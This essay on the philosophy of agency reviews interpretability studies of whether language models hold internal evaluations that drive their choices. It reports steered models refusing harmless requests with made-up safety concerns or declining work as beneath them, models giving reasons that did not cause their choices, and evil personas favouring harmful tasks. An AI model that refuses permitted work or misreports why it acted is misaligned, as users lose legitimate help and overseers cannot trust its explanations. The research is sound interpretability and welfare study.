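Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents, since people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences. For simpler systems, the result often depends on whether we include the process that created them. A thermostat won't adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the frozen policy left after training generally doesn't count as an agent. Butlin, however, holds that a reinforcement learning system remains an agent after its training ends.

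The test can also exclude a system that evaluates its options. Suppose the original agent works out the value of each step from a map it can't revise. After the swap, it still predicts fruit on the right, ranks that above a fall, and steps off the cliff every time we put it back. Its evaluations cause these steps, so it meets the causal criterion, but it fails the test because it doesn't adapt.

Other systems pass without evaluating any options. Imagine a machine that repeats its last step unless that step ended in a fall, and then switches sides. After the swap it falls once and then goes left every time. The machine never compares going left with going right, though one could call the signal from its fall detector a negative evaluation of the step it has just taken. A species is a more extreme case, because it can adapt without anyone, or anything in the species, considering the change.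 In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up to the work on discovering agents, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat evolution as one of several ways of adapting, and observe that a species may grow warmer fur over many generations where a human would put on a coat.

A version of Block's argument also applies here. Each trial on the ledge ends in either fruit or a fall, so twenty trials can go in $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million. An engineer could write a table that lists the agent's next step for every possible record of past trials. After the swap, the record includes more and more falls on the right, and the step listed for those records is "left". A phone could store this table, and an agent that used it would seem to learn from experience exactly as the agent with action values does.

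The causal test fails to find an evaluation in these cases because the experimenter changes only the fruit and the cliff, and then observes the policy. Many different mechanisms could connect those changes to the policy. To find out whether an evaluation connects them, the experimenter would have to change something inside the agent.

### Whether good adaptation requires an inner model

A mathematical result narrows this gap. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent adapts if it finds a policy that falls short of the best possible result by no more than a fixed amount.

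In this case, facts about behaviour imply something about inner structure. If the swap were only one of hundreds of changes, such as changes to the ice, the fog or the agent's legs, an agent that coped well with all of them would have to contain information about what leads to what. That supports the idea that flexible agents represent the results of their options. It doesn't show that they represent one result as better than another, because a causal model describes what leads to what without ranking the results. We can also infer less about mechanism if "has learned a model" means merely that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour, since a large enough table would also have a model in that sense.

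### Frames of reference

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgment about agency depends on choices like this one. On their account, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the frame of reference we choose.

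- A person exploring with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables we include in our causal model.
- Any behaviour at all fits some goal. A rock may have the goal of rolling downhill, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. We need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
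- A rule that sends an agent left when it sees fruit on the left and right when it sees fruit on the right is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't if we require the rule itself to change.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their method depends on the choice of variables. When they apply it to an actor-critic system in full detail, they find two agents, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict the reward. When they leave out some variables, they find only one. A critique on LessWrong, also titled *Discovering Agents*, adds that the formalism doesn't specify which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, a distinction the method needs.

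Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that choices are needed, but less persuasively that these choices are arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts regardless of what anyone thinks. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. When an anarchic hand lifts a cup of tea, we can draw the boundary around the patient or around whatever controls the hand. The ownership condition gives a reason to treat these as separate, because what the patient knows about the tea doesn't affect the hand. That reason depends on how the parts influence one another, and an observer can be wrong about it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and their argument is philosophical, without a formal definition or proof.

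### Kagan and colleagues on behaviour

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They also argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether something is an agent. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain may be unable to carry out its intentions because of its body. Systems that behave alike may also work quite differently inside, so inferring agency from performance risks confusing an agent with a good imitation.

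The poker example shows only that what a system happens to do can mislead us. Someone who defines agency by behaviour can reply that the better player would have won with better cards, which is also a fact about behaviour. Block's machine is a stronger objection, since it would have given a sensible reply to anything anyone might have said.

Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system processes information. Their first class of systems passes information on without changing its kind. Their second class transforms it, but always in the same way, which they write as

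$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

where $I(t)$ is the input at time $t$, $R(t)$ is the output, $\varepsilon(t)$ is random error and $\mathcal{T}$ is a fixed transformation. In the third class, $\mathcal{T}$ itself changes as a result of what the system has done. They hold that only systems of the third class can be agents, though belonging to it isn't enough.

This condition concerns the system's internal workings, but it doesn't require evaluations. The ledge agent with a map it can't revise applies the same rule forever, so it is excluded along with the hundred-entry table, even though the agent compares its options and the table doesn't. It is also hard to say when $\mathcal{T}$ has changed. After a fall, the agent with learned action values has new numbers and therefore acts differently. We can call this a new rule, or we can say that the rule for updating and comparing numbers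 is the same and only the agent's memory has changed. This choice is much like the one that Abel and colleagues describe, so the proposal doesn't entirely avoid the problem of frames.

### List's conditions for free will

List argues that an AI system must meet three conditions to have free will. It must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, which means that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. The alternatives only have to be open when we describe the system in terms of its beliefs and goals, so its hardware may be fully deterministic.

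To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether our best explanation of it has to assume that it does. Such an explanation assumes that the system has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals, and chooses one on that basis. This is almost the functionalist definition of deciding, but the evaluation is assumed as part of an explanation, without anyone having found it inside the system. List notes that one can read the method in a more realist way than Dennett did. The success of an explanation that mentions beliefs and goals can be evidence that a system has them without being what makes it an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive without being what makes them able to.

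List applies the method to a chess computer and concludes that we shouldn't credit it with free will. We can describe it as choosing the move with the highest score, but we can equally describe it, without mentioning choice, as a device with a rule that leads from each position to the next. McCarthy, who counted chess programs as choosing because they compare moves, would disagree. List acknowledges in a footnote that if we can state the rule only by saying that the program plays the highest-scoring move, we may not have removed choice from the description. This difficulty seems serious for chess, because nobody could write out the rule position by position, but it is less serious for the ledge, where the whole rule fits on a page.

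List adds that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that explaining it in any other way is practically infeasible. If this were a definition of agency, an unchanged system could stop being an agent because an engineer acquired better tools for explaining it. On the realist reading, the tools would change only our evidence about whether the system is an agent.

List's account of causal control also differs from the causal criterion. On his account, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action only if the person would perform the action in similar circumstances with that state and would not have performed it without that state. The values of the ledge agent with the idle backup device caused its step, but they fail List's test because the agent would have gone right without them. The climber whose hands always shake when he thinks of dropping his companion satisfies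 both conditions, although he doesn't let go intentionally. List says his conditions may need fine-tuning, and the guidance condition would be a natural addition.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung thinks that a single yes or no can't capture these differences and rates systems on five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | What a system needs to score highly |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It represents how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly |
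| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in |
| Efficacy | It affects the physical world without anyone's help |
| Planning | It can pursue goals over long periods, using learned knowledge of what is useful for what |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or reject them |

Dung's first dimension, goal-directedness, combines two competing views. A system has minimal goal-directedness if it seeks out some states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance. Dung follows Dennett in requiring no particular inner state for this, so bacteria and chess engines qualify. A high score requires goal-directed control, in which the system calculates the value of its actions from separate representations of outcomes and of what leads to them. An agent that only stores a value for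 each action lacks this control. Dung points out that outcome devaluation experiments like Adams and Dickinson's can help distinguish the two kinds of agent.

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for being an agent, so the minimum requirement is behavioural, and inner structure determines how much agency a system has beyond that. The scheme handles some difficult cases well. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on everything else. MacDermott and colleagues, by contrast, don't use the word "agent" for someone who is completely paralysed, because they are interested in systems that act.

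But Dung allows us to say that one system has more agency than another only if its profile is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A planner confined to a video game and a simple robot that moves boxes may therefore not be comparable. A profile also covers only a system's general abilities, so it doesn't show whether the system decided on a particular step.

### Where inner structure changes the verdict

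The table below compares verdicts on systems that step left or right on the ledge. For the adaptation test, fog hides the swap.

| System | Intentional stance | Adaptation test | Causal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that learns where each step leads | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Planner with a map it can't revise | Agent, while the map is accurate | Not an agent | Agent |
| Trained actor, critic deleted | Agent, in the conditions it trained in | Not an agent | Not an agent |
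| Machine that switches sides after a fall | Not an agent, since a simpler rule predicts it as well | Agent | Not an agent |
| Table with an entry for every record of trials | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Planner whose motor has jammed | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent that decides, but its decision doesn't cause the step |

All three accounts agree about the first system and would agree about a rock. For many purposes, judging from behaviour is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a chess program will take their queen doesn't need to know how it picks its moves.

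Dung's distinction separates the learning planner from the table of records, since only the planner represents how good the outcomes are. List's method gives a less definite answer. While we can observe only behaviour, the best explanation of either system may well be that it wants fruit and learns where the fruit is. Once we find the table, we can explain the second system better without mentioning goals. A realist can say that the first explanation was reasonable but mistaken. But if the explanation is what makes something an agent, it is much harder to say what we got wrong.

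Inner structure also matters when something prevents a decision from showing in behaviour. The jammed planner and the paralysed woman can both settle on an option, and no test of their movements would reveal it. A defender of the intentional stance could say that the woman would behave like anyone else if she recovered. She probably would, but the reason is what is going on inside her now.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of an inner evaluation. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever for food less after the food had made them ill elsewhere, and the simplest explanation is that they pressed less because their attitude to the food had changed. In principle, a rat could have a stored response for this exact sequence of events, but it is hard to see how evolution or learning would have put it there. We can be less confident about a machine, because an engineer could have stored the response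 deliberately, or trained the machine to copy one that evaluates its options. But an engineer can also change a value inside the machine and see whether the choice changes.

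## Looking for evaluations that drive choices in language models

Researchers have begun to make this kind of change in language models. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by predicting one token at a time. Developers then usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. If you offer such a model two tasks and ask it to complete one, it picks some tasks much more reliably than others. This pattern doesn't show whether anything inside the model ranks the two tasks or, if so, whether it picks one because of that ranking.

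### Agency and moral status

Researchers look for these evaluations partly for ethical reasons. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the first report on a project that Butlin supervised, takes two possible grounds of moral status from Long and colleagues (2024). These are sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and robust agency, the pursuit of goals through the right kinds of mental state. Desires are plausible candidates for these states, because things can go better or worse for someone who wants something.

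The report also cites Butlin (2026) for the point that, on many philosophical views, desires are evaluations that drive behaviour. If that is right, a ranking that never affected what a model did would not be a desire and would not support a claim to robust agency. The causal criterion would then matter to ethics as well as to the theory of action. But even an evaluation that drove behaviour would be only one part of robust agency. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), the fuller paper from the same project, says that its experiments don't test whether models are conscious or have welfare.

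### Fitting values to choices

Gilg and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and had the model choose between two at a time. From the choices they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task. The first report gives the rule that connects utilities to choices as

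$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. If two tasks have the same utility, the model picks each half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the model picks A 84% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 98%. When the researchers repeated the measurement three times for the first report, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

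Utilities of this kind only summarize choices. An observer could assign them to a system that makes no comparisons, as Hayden and Niv pointed out about brains. The utilities may also depend on how the questions are asked. Gilg and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who warn that question format strongly affects what such studies measure. So the researchers looked for something inside the model that corresponded to the utilities.

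As Gemma processes a text, each of its 62 layers produces a list of 5,376 numbers for every token, called activations. A linear readout multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{\mu}$ the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the utilities of 4,000 tasks from the activations at the end of each request. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the predicted utility rises as the activations move in that direction.

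For example, with two activations, suppose $x = (2, 1)$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$. The predicted utility is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. If we add three times $w$ to the activations, they become $(3.8, 3.4)$ and the prediction rises to 5. If we subtract twice $w$ from the original activations, they become $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $w$, and the prediction falls to 0. The researchers later made both kinds of change to Gemma.

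The readout's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 on tasks it had not seen. The correlation fell only to 0.83 when the researchers trained the readout without one topic and tested it on that topic. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the two correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A readout trained on the output of a separate program that only encodes a text's content did worse, so the models' activations contain more information about their choices than that program's encoding of the tasks does.

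### Two definitions of an evaluation

The project's two accounts define evaluative representations differently. The first report describes them roughly as internal states that encode "how much do i want this?" and help drive choice. In the later paper, they only have to represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context.

The first definition makes an effect on choice part of being an evaluation, so the causal criterion adds little to the evaluation-only criterion. The second definition lets us ask whether a model evaluates its options before we ask whether the evaluation affects its choices. But Gilg and colleagues have only moved the causal requirement from the definition to the tests, which look for three properties that an evaluative representation should have: it predicts preferences, changes when they change, and affects choice.

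Qwen's readout predicts the model's choices well and follows many changes in them, but pushing the model's activations along the readout's direction hardly affects what it chooses. The researchers therefore haven't shown that Qwen has an evaluation under the first definition, though under the second they may have found one that doesn't drive its choices.

### Changing what the model prefers

The researchers fitted the readout to past choices, so it could have learned that Gemma usually picks mathematics and be detecting only mathematics. Adams and Dickinson dealt with a similar problem by making a food unpleasant while leaving the lever unchanged. The equivalent here is to change what the model prefers while leaving the task unchanged.

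Gilg and colleagues did this by giving Gemma instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". The instructions changed how often Gemma chose tasks about cheese, and the readout's predictions changed accordingly, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a harder version, the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, so a liking for one could conflict with a dislike of the other, and the correlation was still 0.86 or higher. The hardest version used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which might make the character fascinated or bored by talks on AI. Comparing the readout's predictions under the two biographies identified the relevant task from a list of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

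Another test used a persona, a character that a prompt tells the model to play. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote a reply to each that did what the request asked. They recorded the readout's score at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

| Readout | Ordinary assistant | "Evil" persona |
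|---|---|---|
| From Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| From the text-only program | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The evil persona reversed the ranking in Gemma but not in the text-only program. This is some evidence that Gemma's readout tracks more than what the text is about. However, the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, or at the end of the request, the gap shrank toward zero without changing sign. The text-only program's ranking of true and false statements did reverse when the prompt told the model to lie, so the program can detect some of what a persona changes.

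The reversal is also hard to use as evidence about deciding because, by the end of the reply, the model has already written the harmful or harmless content. The score may evaluate a completed action, as the ledge agent's critic did during training, rather than an option that is still open. The cheese and biography tests are better evidence about options because the readout scores a task before the model starts it.

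### Pushing the choice

For the third test, Gilg and colleagues changed the activations directly. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the preference direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At the strongest setting they report, the chance that Gemma chose the first task, when it chose at all, rose to about 0.99. When they swapped the signs, it fell to about 0.01. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The intervention worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

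This is closer to replacing the +10 on the ledge than running an electric current through a monkey's brain is, because the researchers could choose both the direction and the tokens. They could also change one task at a time, which gave about half the total effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down reliably made Gemma less likely to choose it, but pushing it up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Perhaps the model already valued most harmless tasks highly.

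The first report had found a much weaker effect and treated the causal evidence as weak. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | First report | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer the direction came from | 31 | 23 |
| Size of the push, as a share of typical activations | 3% | 6% |
| Pairs of tasks | 300 on which the model wavered | 150 balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
| Effect on choice | A shift of about 17% | From about 1% to 99% |

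The choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the increase. A model should be easier to push when its choice between two tasks varies than when it has a firm preference, yet the smaller effect came from the pairs on which its choices varied. The size of the push isn't a good explanation either, since the effect in the first experiment peaked at 3%. The remaining explanation is the layer at which the push was applied. When Gilg and colleagues tried 20 layers, the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and was largest at layer 23. The readout predicts best at around layer 32, so the first experiment seems to have used a layer where the preference was easy to read but it was mostly too late to change it.

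The figures of 1% and 99% somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose layer 23 using 50 pairs, a few of which reappeared in the main test, and set the 6% limit after seeing the results. But the effect is so large that these choices are unlikely to have created it.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Pushing Gemma's activations along a direction can show that the direction is able to control its choices, but not that it usually does. An experimenter could also move your arm by pulling a string tied to your wrist, even though strings don't normally move your arm.

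Gilg and colleagues tested this by removing the activations' component along the direction. Gemma's most frequent choice stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where pushing worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, and agreement with the original choices ranged from about 75% to 96%.

One explanation is that other directions compensated for the missing one. After removing the preference direction, the researchers trained a new readout on what remained. This readout predicted utilities almost as well for familiar kinds of task but failed on new topics. Gemma therefore has other, more specific information it could use to choose, much as other brain regions seem to compensate when experimenters inactivate a monkey's LIP. Another explanation is that Gemma normally uses this more specific information, and the general preference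 direction matters only when someone pushes it. The paper also suggests that removing one direction out of thousands may be too small a change to matter, but the random removals were just as small and did make a difference.

A more informative test would keep Gemma's activations within their normal range along the direction. Researchers could measure how far along it the activations lie for a task Gemma likes and for one it dislikes, swap only those two values, and see whether the choice reverses. They would also have to hold fixed any other directions that might compensate. If the choice then reversed, it would be much harder to argue that the direction merely accompanies the decision.

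The failure to steer Qwen is also hard to interpret. Its readout was slightly more accurate than Gemma's, but pushing along it changed choices about fifteen times less, and much larger pushes didn't help. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make a push at a single layer less effective.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that a readout can also be good at detecting something without being good at changing it. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is higher for true statements than for false ones, but the same noise raises and lowers both numbers. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the noise. But the best way to push the state toward "true" is to raise only the first number, since the second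 has nothing to do with truth.

To compare detectors with pushes, Sadeghi and Becker constructed a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average states for the two kinds of text, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the states vary within each kind, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for this variation, which helps detection. When $\lambda$ is large, the direction is almost the plain difference between the averages. They tested these directions in three models, always allowing the same amount of disruption to the models' predictions about unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for pushing were at least as close to the plain difference as the best ones for detecting.

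They studied truthfulness and sentiment, not preferences between tasks, so their result doesn't show what happened in Qwen. But it does mean Qwen might have an evaluation that drives its choices, even though pushing its activations along the readout direction has little effect on those choices.

### A choice stored before the first word

The decisions that interest functionalists need a step between evaluating and acting, and Gilg and colleagues have tentative evidence of something like it. They showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and then in the reverse order, and copied its activations at the marker that ends the user's turn from the second run into the first. Doing this at every layer flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying at any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of the choices, while copying at layer 35, or at layer 24 or earlier, flipped almost none.

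The marker comes before Gemma has written anything, so the pasted activations seem to carry a choice that Gemma is about to express. In a smaller set of cases, the flip rate was about 84%, and it fell to about 31% when the first run contained two completely different tasks. Since some choices still flipped, part of what the pasted activations carry seems to be a choice of position, regardless of which task is there.

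The stored choice resembles an intention more than an evaluation, because it specifies what to do without representing it as good, and it affects the output. The order of the layers also fits this reading, since pushing on the tasks works mainly in layers 17 to 26 and pasting the choice works mainly in layers 28 to 34. An evaluation of each task could produce a choice, which then produces the first word, as the amended causal criterion requires. But an intention also keeps a plan in place and resists reconsideration, and a state that lasts only an instant before the first word may do neither. The experiment also doesn't show that the preference direction normally produces the stored choice.

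### Pain, pleasure and points

In an earlier behavioural study, Keeling and colleagues (2024) offered models points for choosing certain numbers and told them that some choices would bring pain or pleasure. Some models gave up points to avoid the pain or get the pleasure, and did so more often when it was described as more intense. These models might have been weighing the pain or pleasure against the points, or they might have learned from human writing that people avoid what a text calls painful and seek what it calls pleasant.

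Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internals of Gemma-2-9B while it played a version of this game. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also cause pain, and in others, choosing 2 would also bring pleasure. Without either addition, the model chose 3. It almost never chose 3 when 3 came with pain, and often chose 2 when 2 came with pleasure.

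From the first layers onward, a linear readout could perfectly separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts. This is unsurprising because one set contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", and a simple word count also did fairly well. Bianco and Shiller also tested the readouts on the same prompts they had fitted them to, so the accuracy shows what information is accessible in this game, not how well the readouts would do elsewhere.

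To test for a causal effect, they pushed the activations along the direction from pain to pleasure and measured how strongly the model favoured the answer "2" over "3". The push changed this preference, most strongly at layer 14 of the 16 layers they studied. When they intervened on smaller parts of the model, the effect seemed to be spread over many of those parts.

It is hard to tell what this shows about whether the model evaluates the options. Attaching pain to 3 or pleasure to 2 should make the model more likely to choose 2. If the model were evaluating the options, making the pain seem more pleasant should make it choose 3 more often, and making the pleasure seem more pleasant should make it choose 2 more often. A push that moved the model toward the same number on every prompt would look more like a change in which number it says than a change in how good an option seems. In Gilg and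 colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the effect followed whichever task they pushed.

### Whether things are going well

An agent may also evaluate how well its current approach is working. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such an evaluation in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. In the first paragraph written after the assistant had found the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it. The resulting direction should represent the difference between not yet having succeeded and having succeeded.

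The direction also affected the model's behavior outside this game. On competition mathematics problems, activations along it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing the model up the direction made it change approach less often and made it more likely to say that its answer would be correct, while pushing it down had the opposite effects. When the model wrote computer code, an upward push led to fewer comments and shorter solutions.

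This state evaluates something and affects what the model does next, but it doesn't seem to rank options. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in the user's list, the model did not choose it more often. The model is closer to the machine on the ledge, which keeps stepping the same way until it falls, except that the model detects that things are going badly before it gets a wrong answer. Someone who abandons a proof because it isn't working has a reason to stop, but may not yet have compared that proof with another.

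An evaluation can also affect behaviour to which it is irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer particular words, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The direction then responded more strongly to those words. When asked to use their preferred words as names in computer code, the trained models wrote fewer comments. An evaluation of the words caused this change, but the words had nothing to do with how much explanation the code needed. This resembles the climber's problem more than a sensible decision.

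### Whether "good" is separate from "true"

The preference direction may track something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones in Gemma by about 1.9 standard deviations. False statements scored higher when the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar. A person can believe a statement without being glad that it is true, so one might doubt that the direction represents liking.

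Lu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction of this kind in another Qwen model, starting from the model's stated judgments of value. Pushing along the direction changed the model's answers about sentiment, what is good and what is true. Perhaps these models have a general state of assent that covers both accepting a claim and agreeing to act. If so, the state could still drive choices between tasks, but calling it a desire without qualification would be misleading.

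At Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gilg and colleagues report that Sofroniew's team had the model write stories about different emotions, found directions for 171 emotion concepts, and changed what the model wrote by pushing along those directions. A fear direction, for example, might make a whole text more fearful without making one option seem worse than another. To test whether it contributes to decisions, researchers would have to attach it to one option and see whether the model avoided that option in particular.

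### Stated preferences and written reasons

A model's evaluations would be much easier to study if it could report them. In the first report, the researchers asked Gemma to rate single tasks and pushed along the preference direction at different points in the text. Pushing at the tokens of the task had no noticeable effect on the rating, although it did shift choices between tasks. Pushing at the start of the model's turn raised or lowered its ratings in two of three formats. Ratings and choices may therefore depend on the direction at different points in the text, so a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the other.

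Reasons that a model gives after choosing can't have produced the choice. In the choice experiments, Gemma had to begin its answer by naming the task, and the pasting experiment suggests that the choice was largely in place before that. Gilg and colleagues also pushed Gemma while it answered open-ended requests. It refused harmless requests and cited made-up safety concerns when they pushed it down, and it sometimes turned down work as beneath it when they pushed it up. In both cases the push had made the difference, but the model gave another reason. Participants in the choice blindness experiments did something similar when they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

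Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can affect the answer, because each word becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. But something else may have shaped both the reasoning and the answer. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model toward a judgment led it to write a rationale that fitted the judgment, even when this made it less factually accurate. Jiang and colleagues' push affected both what their model said about its chances of success and whether it changed its approach, which is evidence that its expressed confidence and its persistence have a common cause, not that one produces the other. To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, researchers would have to change a step of it, leave the internal evaluation alone, and see whether the answer changed.

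### Whether the model or the persona decides

A novelist may know that the villain of a book would rather burn down a house than repair it, and write the next scene accordingly. The novelist's representation of this preference helps cause what the villain does, but the novelist doesn't want to burn anything down. A language model that has learned to continue stories and conversations needs similar information about its characters. The preference direction might therefore represent what the current character likes rather than what the model itself likes.

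A description of the character's preferences would pass all three tests. It would predict the character's choices, change when the prompt changed the character, and alter the choices if someone altered it. The first report also found that activations in a version of Gemma without the assistant training predicted the trained model's preferences, though less well and with a larger drop on new topics. The report gives two possible explanations. The model might have descriptive features that correlate with value, which the assistant training later turns into evaluations. Or it might learn what any character it is playing values, in which case the candidate for agency is the character, not the model.

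A functionalist can make sense of the second explanation, though it sounds strange. The novelist has other desires, such as wanting to finish a good book, and these explain why the novelist writes the scene. If a model has no such desires, the character's evaluations may be the only ones that determine what it does. Experiments on a single direction can't show whether the model has such desires, because that depends on the rest of the model.

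The personas that Gilg and colleagues studied seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating things without sharing a set of preferences. They trained readouts on seven personas, including the ordinary assistant, and applied each readout to the others. Each readout predicted another persona's preferences better than one could by assuming that the two personas had the same preferences. For example, the evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but the assistant's readout still predicted them at +0.24. When the readouts were wrong, their errors leaned toward the preferences of the persona they were trained on, and not especially toward the assistant's. These results count against the simple view that every persona is a mask worn by the same underlying agent.

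That sharing has limits. In the first report, a readout trained on the ordinary assistant scored −0.16 at predicting the same cruel character's preferences, so the positive result may depend on details of the method. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of describing one in a prompt, a readout trained on either version was almost no use for predicting the other's preferences.

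Pushing along the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of all six prompted personas, and could make the evil one choose a harmless task. This is evidence that the direction doesn't only make the model follow its persona's description more closely, since that should have pushed the evil persona toward harm. But it would be odd to call the harmless choice the evil persona's decision, because the researchers set the evaluation from outside and nothing in the persona's description could affect the push. By the ownership condition, the choices the persona makes without the push are more its own, because changing one sentence about its interests can change how it evaluates a task and what it then chooses.

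Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas are more likely than models to have welfare, because welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Gemma as a whole doesn't have these, since it avoids harmful tasks in one conversation and seeks them out in another. A person's preferences can change too, but usually not because they have read a new paragraph. We need to specify which persona Gemma is playing before it makes sense to ask whether it would rather solve an equation or write a threatening letter.
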